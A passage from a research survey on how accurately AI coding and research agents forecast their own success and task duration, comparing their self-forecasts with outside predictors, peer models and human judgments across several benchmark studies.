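| After the run, when asked to find bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

Before the run, Gemini forecast a 99% chance of success on average, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. All three models made the same pre-run prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

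An outsider who knew only each agent's overall success rate and forecast that rate for every task would have had Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' forecasts before the run scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. Their best score after the run was 0.26, worse than all three of the outsider's scores.

### During the run

An agent learns a lot about a task by working on it, so Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve during a run. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. They told each model that it would be graded on the accuracy of its forecasts, not on whether it fixed the bug.

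All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less so. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. They quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve, which separated successes from failures. They then slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail, which closed the gap.

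The late part of that pattern is hard to interpret. When a run ended before the 70th tool call, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward to the remaining steps. Their later figures therefore mix finished and unfinished runs, and don't show how well an agent can judge work still in progress.

Barkan and colleagues also expected reasoning models to forecast better, because training in reasoning might teach a model to notice when it has gone wrong. But they did about as well as the other models or worse on both overconfidence and AUROC. In the most direct comparison, GPT-5.1 had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than at the start only when it ran without reasoning. The Claude models could use only 4,096 tokens for reasoning, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

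Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern they call "cold feet". This drop did little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, as average confidence in the two groups stayed within five percentage points throughout. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though it had only 22 successes.

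Claude's forecasts also show that the average level can be misleading. Claude was overconfident by 31 points at the first checkpoint and by 10 at the second, then underconfident by 10 at the third. Its mean forecast must have matched its success rate at some point between the second and third checkpoints, even though its AUROC was then 0.52, close to guessing.

The studies differ in too many ways to show why confidence moved in opposite directions. They used different models and benchmarks, and Kaddour and colleagues prompted the forecaster to look for signs of confusion. A fresh session that reads three quarters of a run may also treat the unfinished job as a bad sign, which doesn't help it predict the outcome because every run is unfinished at that point.

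Other agents have remained too confident after making a mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that forecasts made late in the run were overconfident in all four set-ups it tested, while early forecasts were too high for some models and too low for others. In the household game ALFWorld, two models reported more than 84% confidence in their action at the step where they made their first error. They recovered from the error in about six in ten of these runs but completed the task in fewer than one in ten, because recovering had used up too many of their steps. A good forecaster would need to consider how many steps remained as well as whether the agent had recovered.

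Early forecasts sometimes fail because the agent later drops the plan they were based on. In *Last Step Matters*, agents searching the web for obscure facts changed their line of search an average of 8.5 times per run on one benchmark. In the steps before the last change, confidence had almost no relation to the outcome, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps after that change, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5.

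On command-line tasks, the same study found that agents changed direction less often and made better early forecasts. Halfway through, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. A command can alter files that later steps depend on, which makes starting over difficult, so an early forecast is more likely to be about the work the agent finally submits. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, but the result shows that midpoint forecasts aren't always weak.

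### After the run

Being able to examine the finished work after a run did not make forecasting easier in Kaddour and colleagues' study. At that point, the forecasters put the chance of success at 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, compared with actual rates of 35%, 22% and 27%. Across all the study's methods, 62% of forecasts for failed runs were at least 70%, while only 11% of forecasts for successful runs were below 30%.

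All three models had a lower AUROC after the run than before it. The 95% intervals are wide, though.

| | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |

Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.53 to 0.51. None of the three differences is statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the patch didn't help noticeably. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three point the same way, but three independent differences would do that a quarter of the time by chance. The agreement is even weaker evidence here because the models attempted the same tasks, so the differences aren't independent.

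Kaddour and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. They think that once a forecaster sees a patch, it judges how plausible the patch looks instead of how hard the task is. In one of their examples, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the run, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success. It identified the main risk, that the agent would need the exact name of the setting in Chromium, the underlying browser software, and had no reference to look it up in. After reading the finished patch, a forecaster gave an 82% chance because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

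The example shows what anchoring would look like, but confidence didn't generally rise after the run. Average forecasts were 3 points higher after the run than before it for GPT, 3 points lower for Claude and 22 points lower for Gemini. Anchoring could still explain the poor ranking, since forecasts would cluster at a high level if nearly every patch looked plausible. Claude's average also rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% after the run, which fits this explanation, though the later forecaster saw only the patch. Researchers could test for anchoring directly by making a wrong patch look more polished and checking whether the forecast rises.

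Agents in other studies ranked their finished work much better. The average AUROC of 0.85 in *Last Step Matters* came from research tasks, where an agent can compare its answer with each clue in the question. At the end of these runs, confidence was 15 points above its earlier average when the answer was correct and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. (The agents were still overconfident. Their mean forecast was 77% halfway through, when 31% of the runs would succeed, and 65% at the end.)

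Coding agents can't see the hidden tests that decide whether they pass, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the three models tested on command-line tasks had final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87. Those models made their forecasts in the working session, with the output of every command in context, while Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters had only the patch and the code. SWE-bench Pro may also have fewer obviously easy tasks.

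*Last Step Matters* pooled eight attempts at each question, so its AUROCs mostly reflect comparisons between different questions rather than between attempts at the same one. Hathidara measured these two kinds of comparison separately in two agents that had not yet been trained to forecast. Over the first three steps, their between-task AUROCs were about 0.83, but their within-task AUROCs were only 0.61 and 0.46. Those agents used small, older Qwen2.5 models, and nobody has published the same breakdown for the coding agents discussed here.

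### Asking the forecaster to find bugs

If a plausible patch misleads forecasters, making them look for faults might help. Kaddour and colleagues tried this by prompting the forecaster to explore the code, search for edge cases and other ways the patch could fail, and report the problems before giving a probability.

One task was to add a missing identifier to search results in Open Library, an online book catalog. The agent's patch, which failed, added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches by default. With the ordinary prompt, the forecaster judged the change small and sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. With the bug-finding prompt, it found that the function that assembles the response would still leave the field out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

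The prompt lowered mean forecasts by 12 to 15 points and reduced calibration error for all three models. It also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch, because the forecasters took nearly twice as many steps.

Lowering every forecast equally would improve an overconfident agent's calibration, so lower forecasts don't necessarily mean the agent found real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the drop in forecasts separately for successful and failed patches.

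| | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

GPT's forecasts fell almost equally for good and bad patches, so the prompt only made the forecasts more pessimistic. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for bad patches, as one would expect if the search was finding real faults. But neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so a larger test is needed to confirm the improvement in ranking.

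Recalibrating GPT's ordinary forecasts with Platt scaling reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But with an AUROC of only 0.58, most of the recalibrated forecasts will lie close to the 35% average and give a user little help in choosing which patches to check. Recalibration also requires past results, while the prompt can be used on the first task of a new kind.

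Taking the higher of the forecasts made before and after the run gave the best AUROC for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but it gave Gemini only 0.51 and made overconfidence worse. The best figures may be partly due to luck, since several methods were compared on 100 tasks.

### Does having done the work help?

Kaddour and colleagues used fresh sessions, so the forecasters that judged a finished patch never saw the tests the agent had run or the approaches it had abandoned. An agent might forecast better if it judged its work in the same session in which it did the work. Barkan and colleagues did question agents in the same session, and several Sonnet models ranked their runs significantly more accurately when asked to reflect on the answer they had submitted. But that experiment had no fresh sessions for comparison.

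Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, had each agent state its confidence at the end of its run, then had a separate call to the same model read the full transcript and rate the run's chance of success. They used three benchmarks: ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation; AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps through code; and SWE-bench Verified. In the table, the first AUROC in each pair is for the agent's stated confidence and the second is for the separate call's rating.

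| Model | ScienceWorld | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.896, 0.931 | 0.750, 0.811 | 0.698, 0.743 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.922, 0.886 | 0.834, 0.778 | 0.826, 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.853, 0.871 | 0.583, 0.665 | 0.763, 0.781 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943, 0.959 | 0.703, 0.631 | 0.794, 0.794 |

The fresh reader did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the agent did better in three, and one was a tie. On average the reader was ahead by 0.01, so doing the work gave these agents no general advantage over reading about it. The agents' best results were on AppWorld, where Gemini 3.5 Flash led its reader by 0.056 and Claude by 0.072. Those two were also the most successful agents on that benchmark, so stronger agents may benefit from doing the work, but two cases are too few to show a pattern.

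The SWE-bench comparison is less relevant to agents than it looks, because each model wrote its patch in a single call. The models had no long series of actions to draw on, so one would expect the two forecasts to be similar.

The kind of task mattered more than who made the forecast. The agents' AUROCs averaged 0.90 on ScienceWorld but 0.72 on AppWorld, where often every command in a failed run succeeds even though the result is wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues left two other benchmarks, including ALFWorld, out of their main comparison because failure was so visible in the transcript that every method did well.

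### Models released since mid-2026

Agents have become much more successful since these experiments, and this alone changes how overconfident they appear. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 69.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts after a run averaged 77%, which was 55 points above its actual success rate of 22%. The same average forecast from an agent with Fable 5's success rate would be about 3 points too low, even if that agent were no better at telling its successes from its failures.

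A similar effect may explain why one recent model rated itself too low. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, had agents rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. When they had finished, the agents estimated their score from 0 to 100, and hidden tests determined the real one. (This is an estimate of how good the work is, not a probability of success, but it can be too high in the same way.)

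Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their ratings had little relation to their real scores. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low.

Opus 5's average score was 96.8%, so it had far more room to underrate itself than to overrate itself. On the source code of the PHP language, one of the few programs where it did badly, both it and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed about 70%, while the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Opus 5 may therefore be cautious about good work and still fail to notice when its work is very poor. These studies were preliminary, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 only on questions about time.

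Forecasts made before a run are still too high. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on command-line tasks, with two 9-billion-parameter models. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. It also attempted each task 32 times, which gives a good estimate of its real chance of success.

| | Overconfidence on the easier benchmark | Overconfidence on the harder benchmark |
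|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All three lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. This roughly matches the survey by Liu and colleagues, which describes small models as overconfident on most tasks and larger ones as overconfident mainly on difficult tasks.

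GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21, much better than the smaller models' 0.30 to 0.40. But it solved 72.8% of those tasks, and a constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored 0.20 or better. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so the smaller model's forecast apparently didn't account for what made the task too hard for it.

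The hardest tasks in this literature are open mathematical problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

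| Forecast | Problems | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The request may have inflated the forecasts, since the model had to find 100 problems and give each at least a 50% chance of success. That can't account for all of the error, because the model solved far fewer of the problems it rated at 80–89% than it had forecast. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as nearly a full proof. For example, it reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. A plausible approach also makes success look likelier than it is in Kaddour and colleagues' account of the browser patch.

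Even so, the model's ratings were useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the AUROC is roughly 0.52 to 0.91 by a standard approximation. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the nine were closely related problems that the model settled with the same argument.

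## How well outside models and people forecast the same outcomes

Before a run, the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied predicted their own success with an AUROC of at most 0.64. Whether that is poor depends on how well an outsider could predict the same outcomes, and few studies have compared the two directly. In two such comparisons, search agents forecast about as well as a regression, and agents did about as well as fresh readers of their transcripts. Two studies from late 2026 extend the comparison to current models and harder tasks.

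### Forecasting the results of one's own experiments

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models act as research agents. Each agent received a recent paper on language processing and its code, then designed five small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the agent set a statistic and a threshold in advance, then gave the probability that the result would pass. A separate model ran all the experiments, regardless of the forecasts.

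The outside evaluators were fresh sessions of the same six models. They saw the paper and the five written plans, but not the code or the agent's reasoning and forecasts, and they couldn't search the literature. Every model forecast the results of every agent's experiments, 415 in all.

The agents had an average Brier score of 0.192. Fresh sessions of the same model scored 0.006 worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 0.021 in the agents' favor to 0.009 in the fresh sessions' favor). Both did better than forecasting the base rate from the other papers' experiments, which scored 0.240.

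| Experiments designed by | Share that passed | Agent's Brier score | Fresh session of the same model | Mean forecast of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.187 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.188 |

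The average of all six outside sessions' forecasts scored 0.179, which is 0.013 better than the agents' score. Without the experiments of GPT-6 Luna, one of the two smaller models, that lead shrinks to about 0.002. Luna's own forecasts were worse than a constant forecast of 29%, which would have scored 0.206. Averaging also improves the outside score because the forecasters' errors partly cancel. Individually, the six outside models had a mean score of about 0.19, the same as the agents.

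The agents had read more than the outsiders, but their forecasts were no better. This is evidence against the idea that doing the preparatory work gives an agent useful private information, though there are several other possible explanations. Half of the agents worked as teams, and the team member who made the forecasts had no tools and hadn't read the code. Each plan also had to be complete enough for another model to carry out, so the agent could know little that wasn't in the plan. And because all but three of the experiments produced a result, the agents were mostly forecasting how an experiment would turn out, not whether they could do the work.

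On average, the two Claude models gave probabilities that were too low, and the other four agents gave ones that were too high.

### A self-forecast against a plain test score

An outside evaluator doesn't have to be a model. It can be a simple measurement of the finished work. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each model attempted each task eight times. The agents could test their work on some provided cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. Afterward, each model read the log of each of its runs and forecast the hidden score. (As in *AgentTime*, these are forecasts of quality, not probabilities of success.)

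Cole and colleagues also scored the finished work on the provided cases, using the same formula as the hidden grader. This development score involves no judgment and is a natural alternative to the agent's forecast.

All 14 models overestimated the hidden score, by 21 points on average on a scale where 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. The development score was also higher than the hidden score, by 18 points. Each model also gave an 80% confidence range for the hidden score. The score fell within that range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

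Cole and colleagues used the development score and the agents' forecasts separately to pick the best of eight attempts at each task. Always choosing the attempt that turned out best would give the largest possible gain over choosing at random. The development score, a plain test score, captured 50% of that gain, and the forecasts, which agents made after reading their own logs, captured 41%. The forecasts were therefore useful for choosing among attempts, but slightly less useful than the development score on these tasks.

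The plain development score is also unreliable on some tasks. One task asked for a way to detect faulty bearings on machines that weren't in the provided data. Every attempt scored perfectly on the provided cases, so the development score couldn't be used to rank them. On that task and a similar one about satellite images, development scores were 67 to 70 points higher than scores on the hidden cases. The agents expected a drop of only 15 to 18 points, so their forecasts were still about 50 points too high.

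In half of all runs, the agent named the risk that its work wouldn't carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were too high by as much as the rest. This resembles the finding that a model can identify the more reliable of two sources without that affecting its choice.

### Forecasts from other agents' results

Neither study included an outsider with a long record of how other agents had done. Item response theory turns such a record into forecasts. In its simplest form, every agent has an ability, every task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

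P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If an agent with an ability of 1.0 attempts a task with a difficulty of 0.2, the difference is 0.8 and its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. On a task with a difficulty of 2.0, the difference is −1.0 and the chance falls to 27%. A fitting procedure chooses the ability and difficulty values to match a table of which agents solved which tasks, and the values have no meaning on their own.

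For a new task, which isn't in that table, *Agent psychometrics* estimates difficulty from features of the task. The features are text embeddings and a language model's ratings of, for example, how much specialist knowledge the task needs or how easily someone could verify the result. A linear regression fitted to tasks with known results relates these features to difficulty.

The method also splits an agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. It can therefore forecast results for a new pairing of a known model with a known scaffold.

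These are the AUROCs on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks from. For the middle column, the predictor had results for other tasks in the benchmark, but for the last column it had results only from three other benchmarks.

| Information used | New tasks | Wholly new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate only | 0.656 | 0.571 |
| Problem statement, rated by a language model | 0.718 | – |
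| Problem statement, as an embedding | 0.726 | – |
| Best full predictor | 0.763 | 0.696 |
| Difficulties fitted with the results being forecast | 0.918 | 0.913 |

The predictor's AUROC of 0.763 pools the results of many agents, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.62 that GPT-5.2-Codex achieved when it forecast its own results, and the gap doesn't show that the outside predictor forecasts better.

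Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 20 of the same 100. A predictor with no information about the tasks forecasts 60% on every task for the stronger agent and 20% for the weaker one. The agents' 80 successes and 120 failures form 9,600 pairs of one success and one failure. The predictor orders 4,800 pairs correctly, gets 800 wrong and ties on 4,000, for an AUROC of 0.71. Its forecasts are useless for choosing which tasks to give either agent. The 0.656 in the table's top row comes from forecasts of this kind, whose AUROC for a single agent would be 0.5.

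The best predictor on new tasks also uses the reference solution and the tests, which someone deciding whether to delegate a real task doesn't have. The rows that use only the problem statement are closer to that person's position, but they pool agents too. The agent's 0.62 is also imprecise. A fair comparison would calculate the predictor's AUROC separately for each agent, on the tasks that agent forecast. This would need only the two sets of forecasts, with no new agent runs.

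The predictor does much worse on a new benchmark, where its best AUROC falls to 0.696. It may be even lower for a user whose tasks don't resemble any benchmark.

Outsiders forecast much better when other agents have already attempted the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, using other agents' success rate on a task as the forecast for a new pairing of model and scaffold gave an AUROC of 0.852. Mixing agents doesn't inflate this figure, since every agent gets the same forecast for a given task. Adding the estimated ability of the model and scaffold raised the AUROC to 0.930, though this increase may again come from differences between agents.

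These results fit the finding by Xiao and colleagues that other models' records help to forecast a model's answers. Such records are less useful for a new bug report, because usually no agent has attempted it. A few cheap agents could try it first, but the forecast would then require several runs.

An outside forecaster also needs to know how able the agent is. A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, so *Agent psychometrics* tested how small a sample of tasks would be enough to estimate ability. An estimate from the known abilities of the model and the scaffold was about as good as one from testing the new pairing on ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, starting with the estimate from known abilities no longer made a difference.

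*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also found that fixed features of a task predict whether agents succeed. These features came from the reference fix, the repository and the wording of the request. Only the repository and the wording are available before anyone has solved the problem.

Once a run is under way, an outsider can use the agent's behavior as well. Mammen and colleagues found that changes in an agent's token probabilities over a run usually predicted success better than their overall level did. Predictors that used the agent's activations did better still, so an outsider limited to outputs loses some accuracy.

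### Models as judges of each other's finished work

A model from another company is the obvious outside evaluator for finished work. Kaddour and colleagues took 25 patches from GPT-5.2-Codex and 25 from Gemini 3 Pro, and had both models forecast whether each patch was correct.

| Patches by | Forecasts by | Mean forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 74% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
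| GPT | Gemini | 91% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Gemini | GPT | 51% | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. These ratings may reflect a real difference in quality, since GPT had the higher success rate on the full set of tasks. Averaged over the two judges, the mean forecast was 73% for a model's own patches and 71% for the other model's, so there was little overall self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own output over equally good work by others.

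The two models differed more in how optimistic their forecasts were. Gemini's forecasts were higher than GPT's for both sets of patches, and its Brier scores were much worse. GPT's forecasts were better calibrated whether it was judging its own patches or Gemini's, so being an outsider did not explain the difference.

The outsiders ranked GPT's patches as well as the agent did, and Gemini's less well. But with only 25 patches, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.25 in either direction. Although the experiment can show a large difference in average forecasts, it can't show which judge is better at telling good patches from bad ones.

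Self-preference is much clearer when a model can see that an answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. The total ranged from about 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's.

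This is close to a test that presents one plan under two labels, and the result favors outside evaluators, at least on the level of confidence. Models were overconfident about answers attributed to the user, and more so about answers attributed to themselves. Better knowledge of the answer can't explain the difference, because the total includes three wrong options.

The result may also explain why Kaddour and colleagues saw so little self-preference. Their forecasters saw each patch in a new session, presented as another agent's work, so they could recognize their own code only by its style. If so, asking an agent for its forecast in a new session could remove some of its overconfidence without using a different model.

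A model's preference for its own output matters most when the alternative is better. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It holds the models to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

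A model with that preference can't be relied on to detect where its own work falls short. The cause may be favoritism, or it may be that the model judges reports by the same standards it used to write its own, which would lead it to choose that report even if the author were hidden. Asking an unrelated model to choose between the two pieces would help separate these explanations. If it also chose the AI's version, the problem would be standards that models share, and replacing the judge with another model wouldn't fix it.

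Several judges may do better than one. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents answered questions and scored their own and each other's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, peer scores tracked accuracy more closely than self-scores did. Some of that advantage may come from pooling several opinions, as it did with Kanke's six forecasters. *Agents-as-Peers* also found that scores changed depending on whether judges could see who had written an answer and on the order of the answers.

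### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can reveal likely errors without giving any forecast. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and then measured how improbable the answer was under a second model. The second model assigns a probability to each token in the answer, and the measure, called cross-model perplexity, is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

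The method is designed to detect confident mistakes. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Its own probabilities barely indicated the error, but Qwen2.5-7B assigned "1942" a low probability.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, cross-model perplexity (a measure of a second model's surprise at the first model's answer) identified wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own token probabilities. The gap between the two models' abilities had no clear relation to how well cross-model perplexity worked on MMLU, so a second model of similar strength could still catch errors if it tended to make different ones. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct worked far less well than measuring its surprise.

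For several pairs of models on TriviaQA, however, the first model's own token probabilities predicted whether its answer was correct better than the second model did. If the first model were asked to forecast its own success, its stated forecast could be more or less accurate than those probabilities. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and wrote short answers. In an agent's long code patch, a second model might assign unusual variable names as low a probability as mistakes.

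*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's own judgment of whether it would be correct with the average judgment of 20 models and with simple text classifiers. On SciCode and OmniMath, which test scientific programming and competition mathematics, a classifier that read the model's attempted answer came out ahead. It used only surface features of the text, so the attempts contained evidence of success or failure that the model's yes-or-no judgment missed. (The classifier did have the advantage of seeing the attempt.)

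An outsider can sometimes forecast a model's performance without using a second model. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, how well they would predict outcomes in tables of data, such as which customers would default. They compared these self-ratings with statistics that anyone could calculate from the models' predictions without knowing the right answers, such as how spread out the predictions were. The self-ratings were less reliable than some of these statistics. The models are old and weren't working as agents, but the approach would suit a user who can run an agent many times but can't check the results.

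Most of the predictions that the coding agents agreed on before the run were wrong. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the three models to look for bugs in finished patches, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right, which was an improvement but still less than half. Models that all predict success on nearly every task will agree whether or not they can tell which tasks will succeed, so their agreement is informative only after someone has corrected their shared optimism.

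### What people expect of models

The decision whether to trust an agent's work usually falls to people, but their forecasts are the least studied. Neither Kanke's study nor Barkan and colleagues' study included human forecasters, and studies of how well developers predict an agent's success on particular tasks are hard to find. The closest evidence is about people judging short answers from earlier models.

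In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. In lens model terms, people relied heavily on length, a cue with little validity.

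When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so much of their error had come from the model's explanations. The observers of student deadlines had also seen a self-forecast before they made their own. A developer who reads an agent's confident summary of its patch may likewise judge the patch less independently than it seems.

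People also have to guess how a model will do on a task from how it did on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 kinds of task. The guesses followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities didn't fit them. As a result, when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. A plausible reason is that people who see a model succeed on hard questions trust it with easier ones, which is less sensible with a model than with a human expert.

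Ren and colleagues had models predict many different columns from the rest within each of 31 collections of data. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in accuracy was between tasks that used the same data, and only 19% was between collections. A user who saw the model do well on one question about a hospital's patients could therefore have inferred little about how it would do on the next. Part of the variation between tasks arose because some columns were hard for any method to predict, but that difficulty also matters to a user who wants to know whether the output is reliable.

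These studies do not show whether people who work with current agents every day forecast better. Regular users see many outcomes, like an outsider who has a record of past results, and they know things about their own code that no benchmark contains. But people can be too optimistic about others even when they have such a record, as Chen and colleagues found among traders betting on strangers' goals.

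An experiment could settle much of this by asking developers for a probability of success before they hand a task to an agent, asking the agent the same question, and scoring both forecasts against the same tests. It would also have to check whether developers learn from each kind of task separately. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) shows one way to do so. Each participant worked with an AI scripted to be right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about images. Because everyone did all three tasks, in varying order, the researchers could measure how much an impression formed on one task carried over to the next. With real agents, the same measurement would show whether developers base their forecasts on the agent's success rate at that kind of task or on a general opinion of the agent.

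## Forecasts of how long a task will take

A developer who hands a task to an agent usually wants to know how long the agent will take, as well as whether it will succeed. The agent's running time is easy to confuse with the time a person would need. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures task difficulty in human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete at a set success rate. But an agent may need only minutes to rebuild a program that would take a person days, so a user can't predict from a time horizon when the agent will finish.

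### Misses as factors

An error of ten minutes is large for a two-minute task but trivial for a five-hour one, so researchers usually express errors as factors. A forecast of 30 minutes for a 10-minute run misses by a factor of 3, as does a forecast of 10 minutes for a 30-minute run. The typical miss is the geometric mean of these factors over all tasks, which is 1 for a perfect forecaster.

The typical miss doesn't show whether longer tasks get longer forecasts. To measure that, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit a straight line to the logarithms:

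log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime)

With a slope β of 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. With a slope of 0, the forecast doesn't depend on the runtime at all. Suppose two agents forecast the same three tasks:

| Actual runtime | Agent A's forecast | Agent B's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
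| 50 minutes | 150 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **Typical miss** | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| **Slope** | 1 | 0 |

The typical misses are almost equal, but A's forecasts are much more useful. Dividing them by three makes them perfect, while no such correction can help B, whose forecasts don't distinguish long tasks from short ones. (A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy, because individual forecasts can still be scattered widely around the line.)

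### Forecasts before a run

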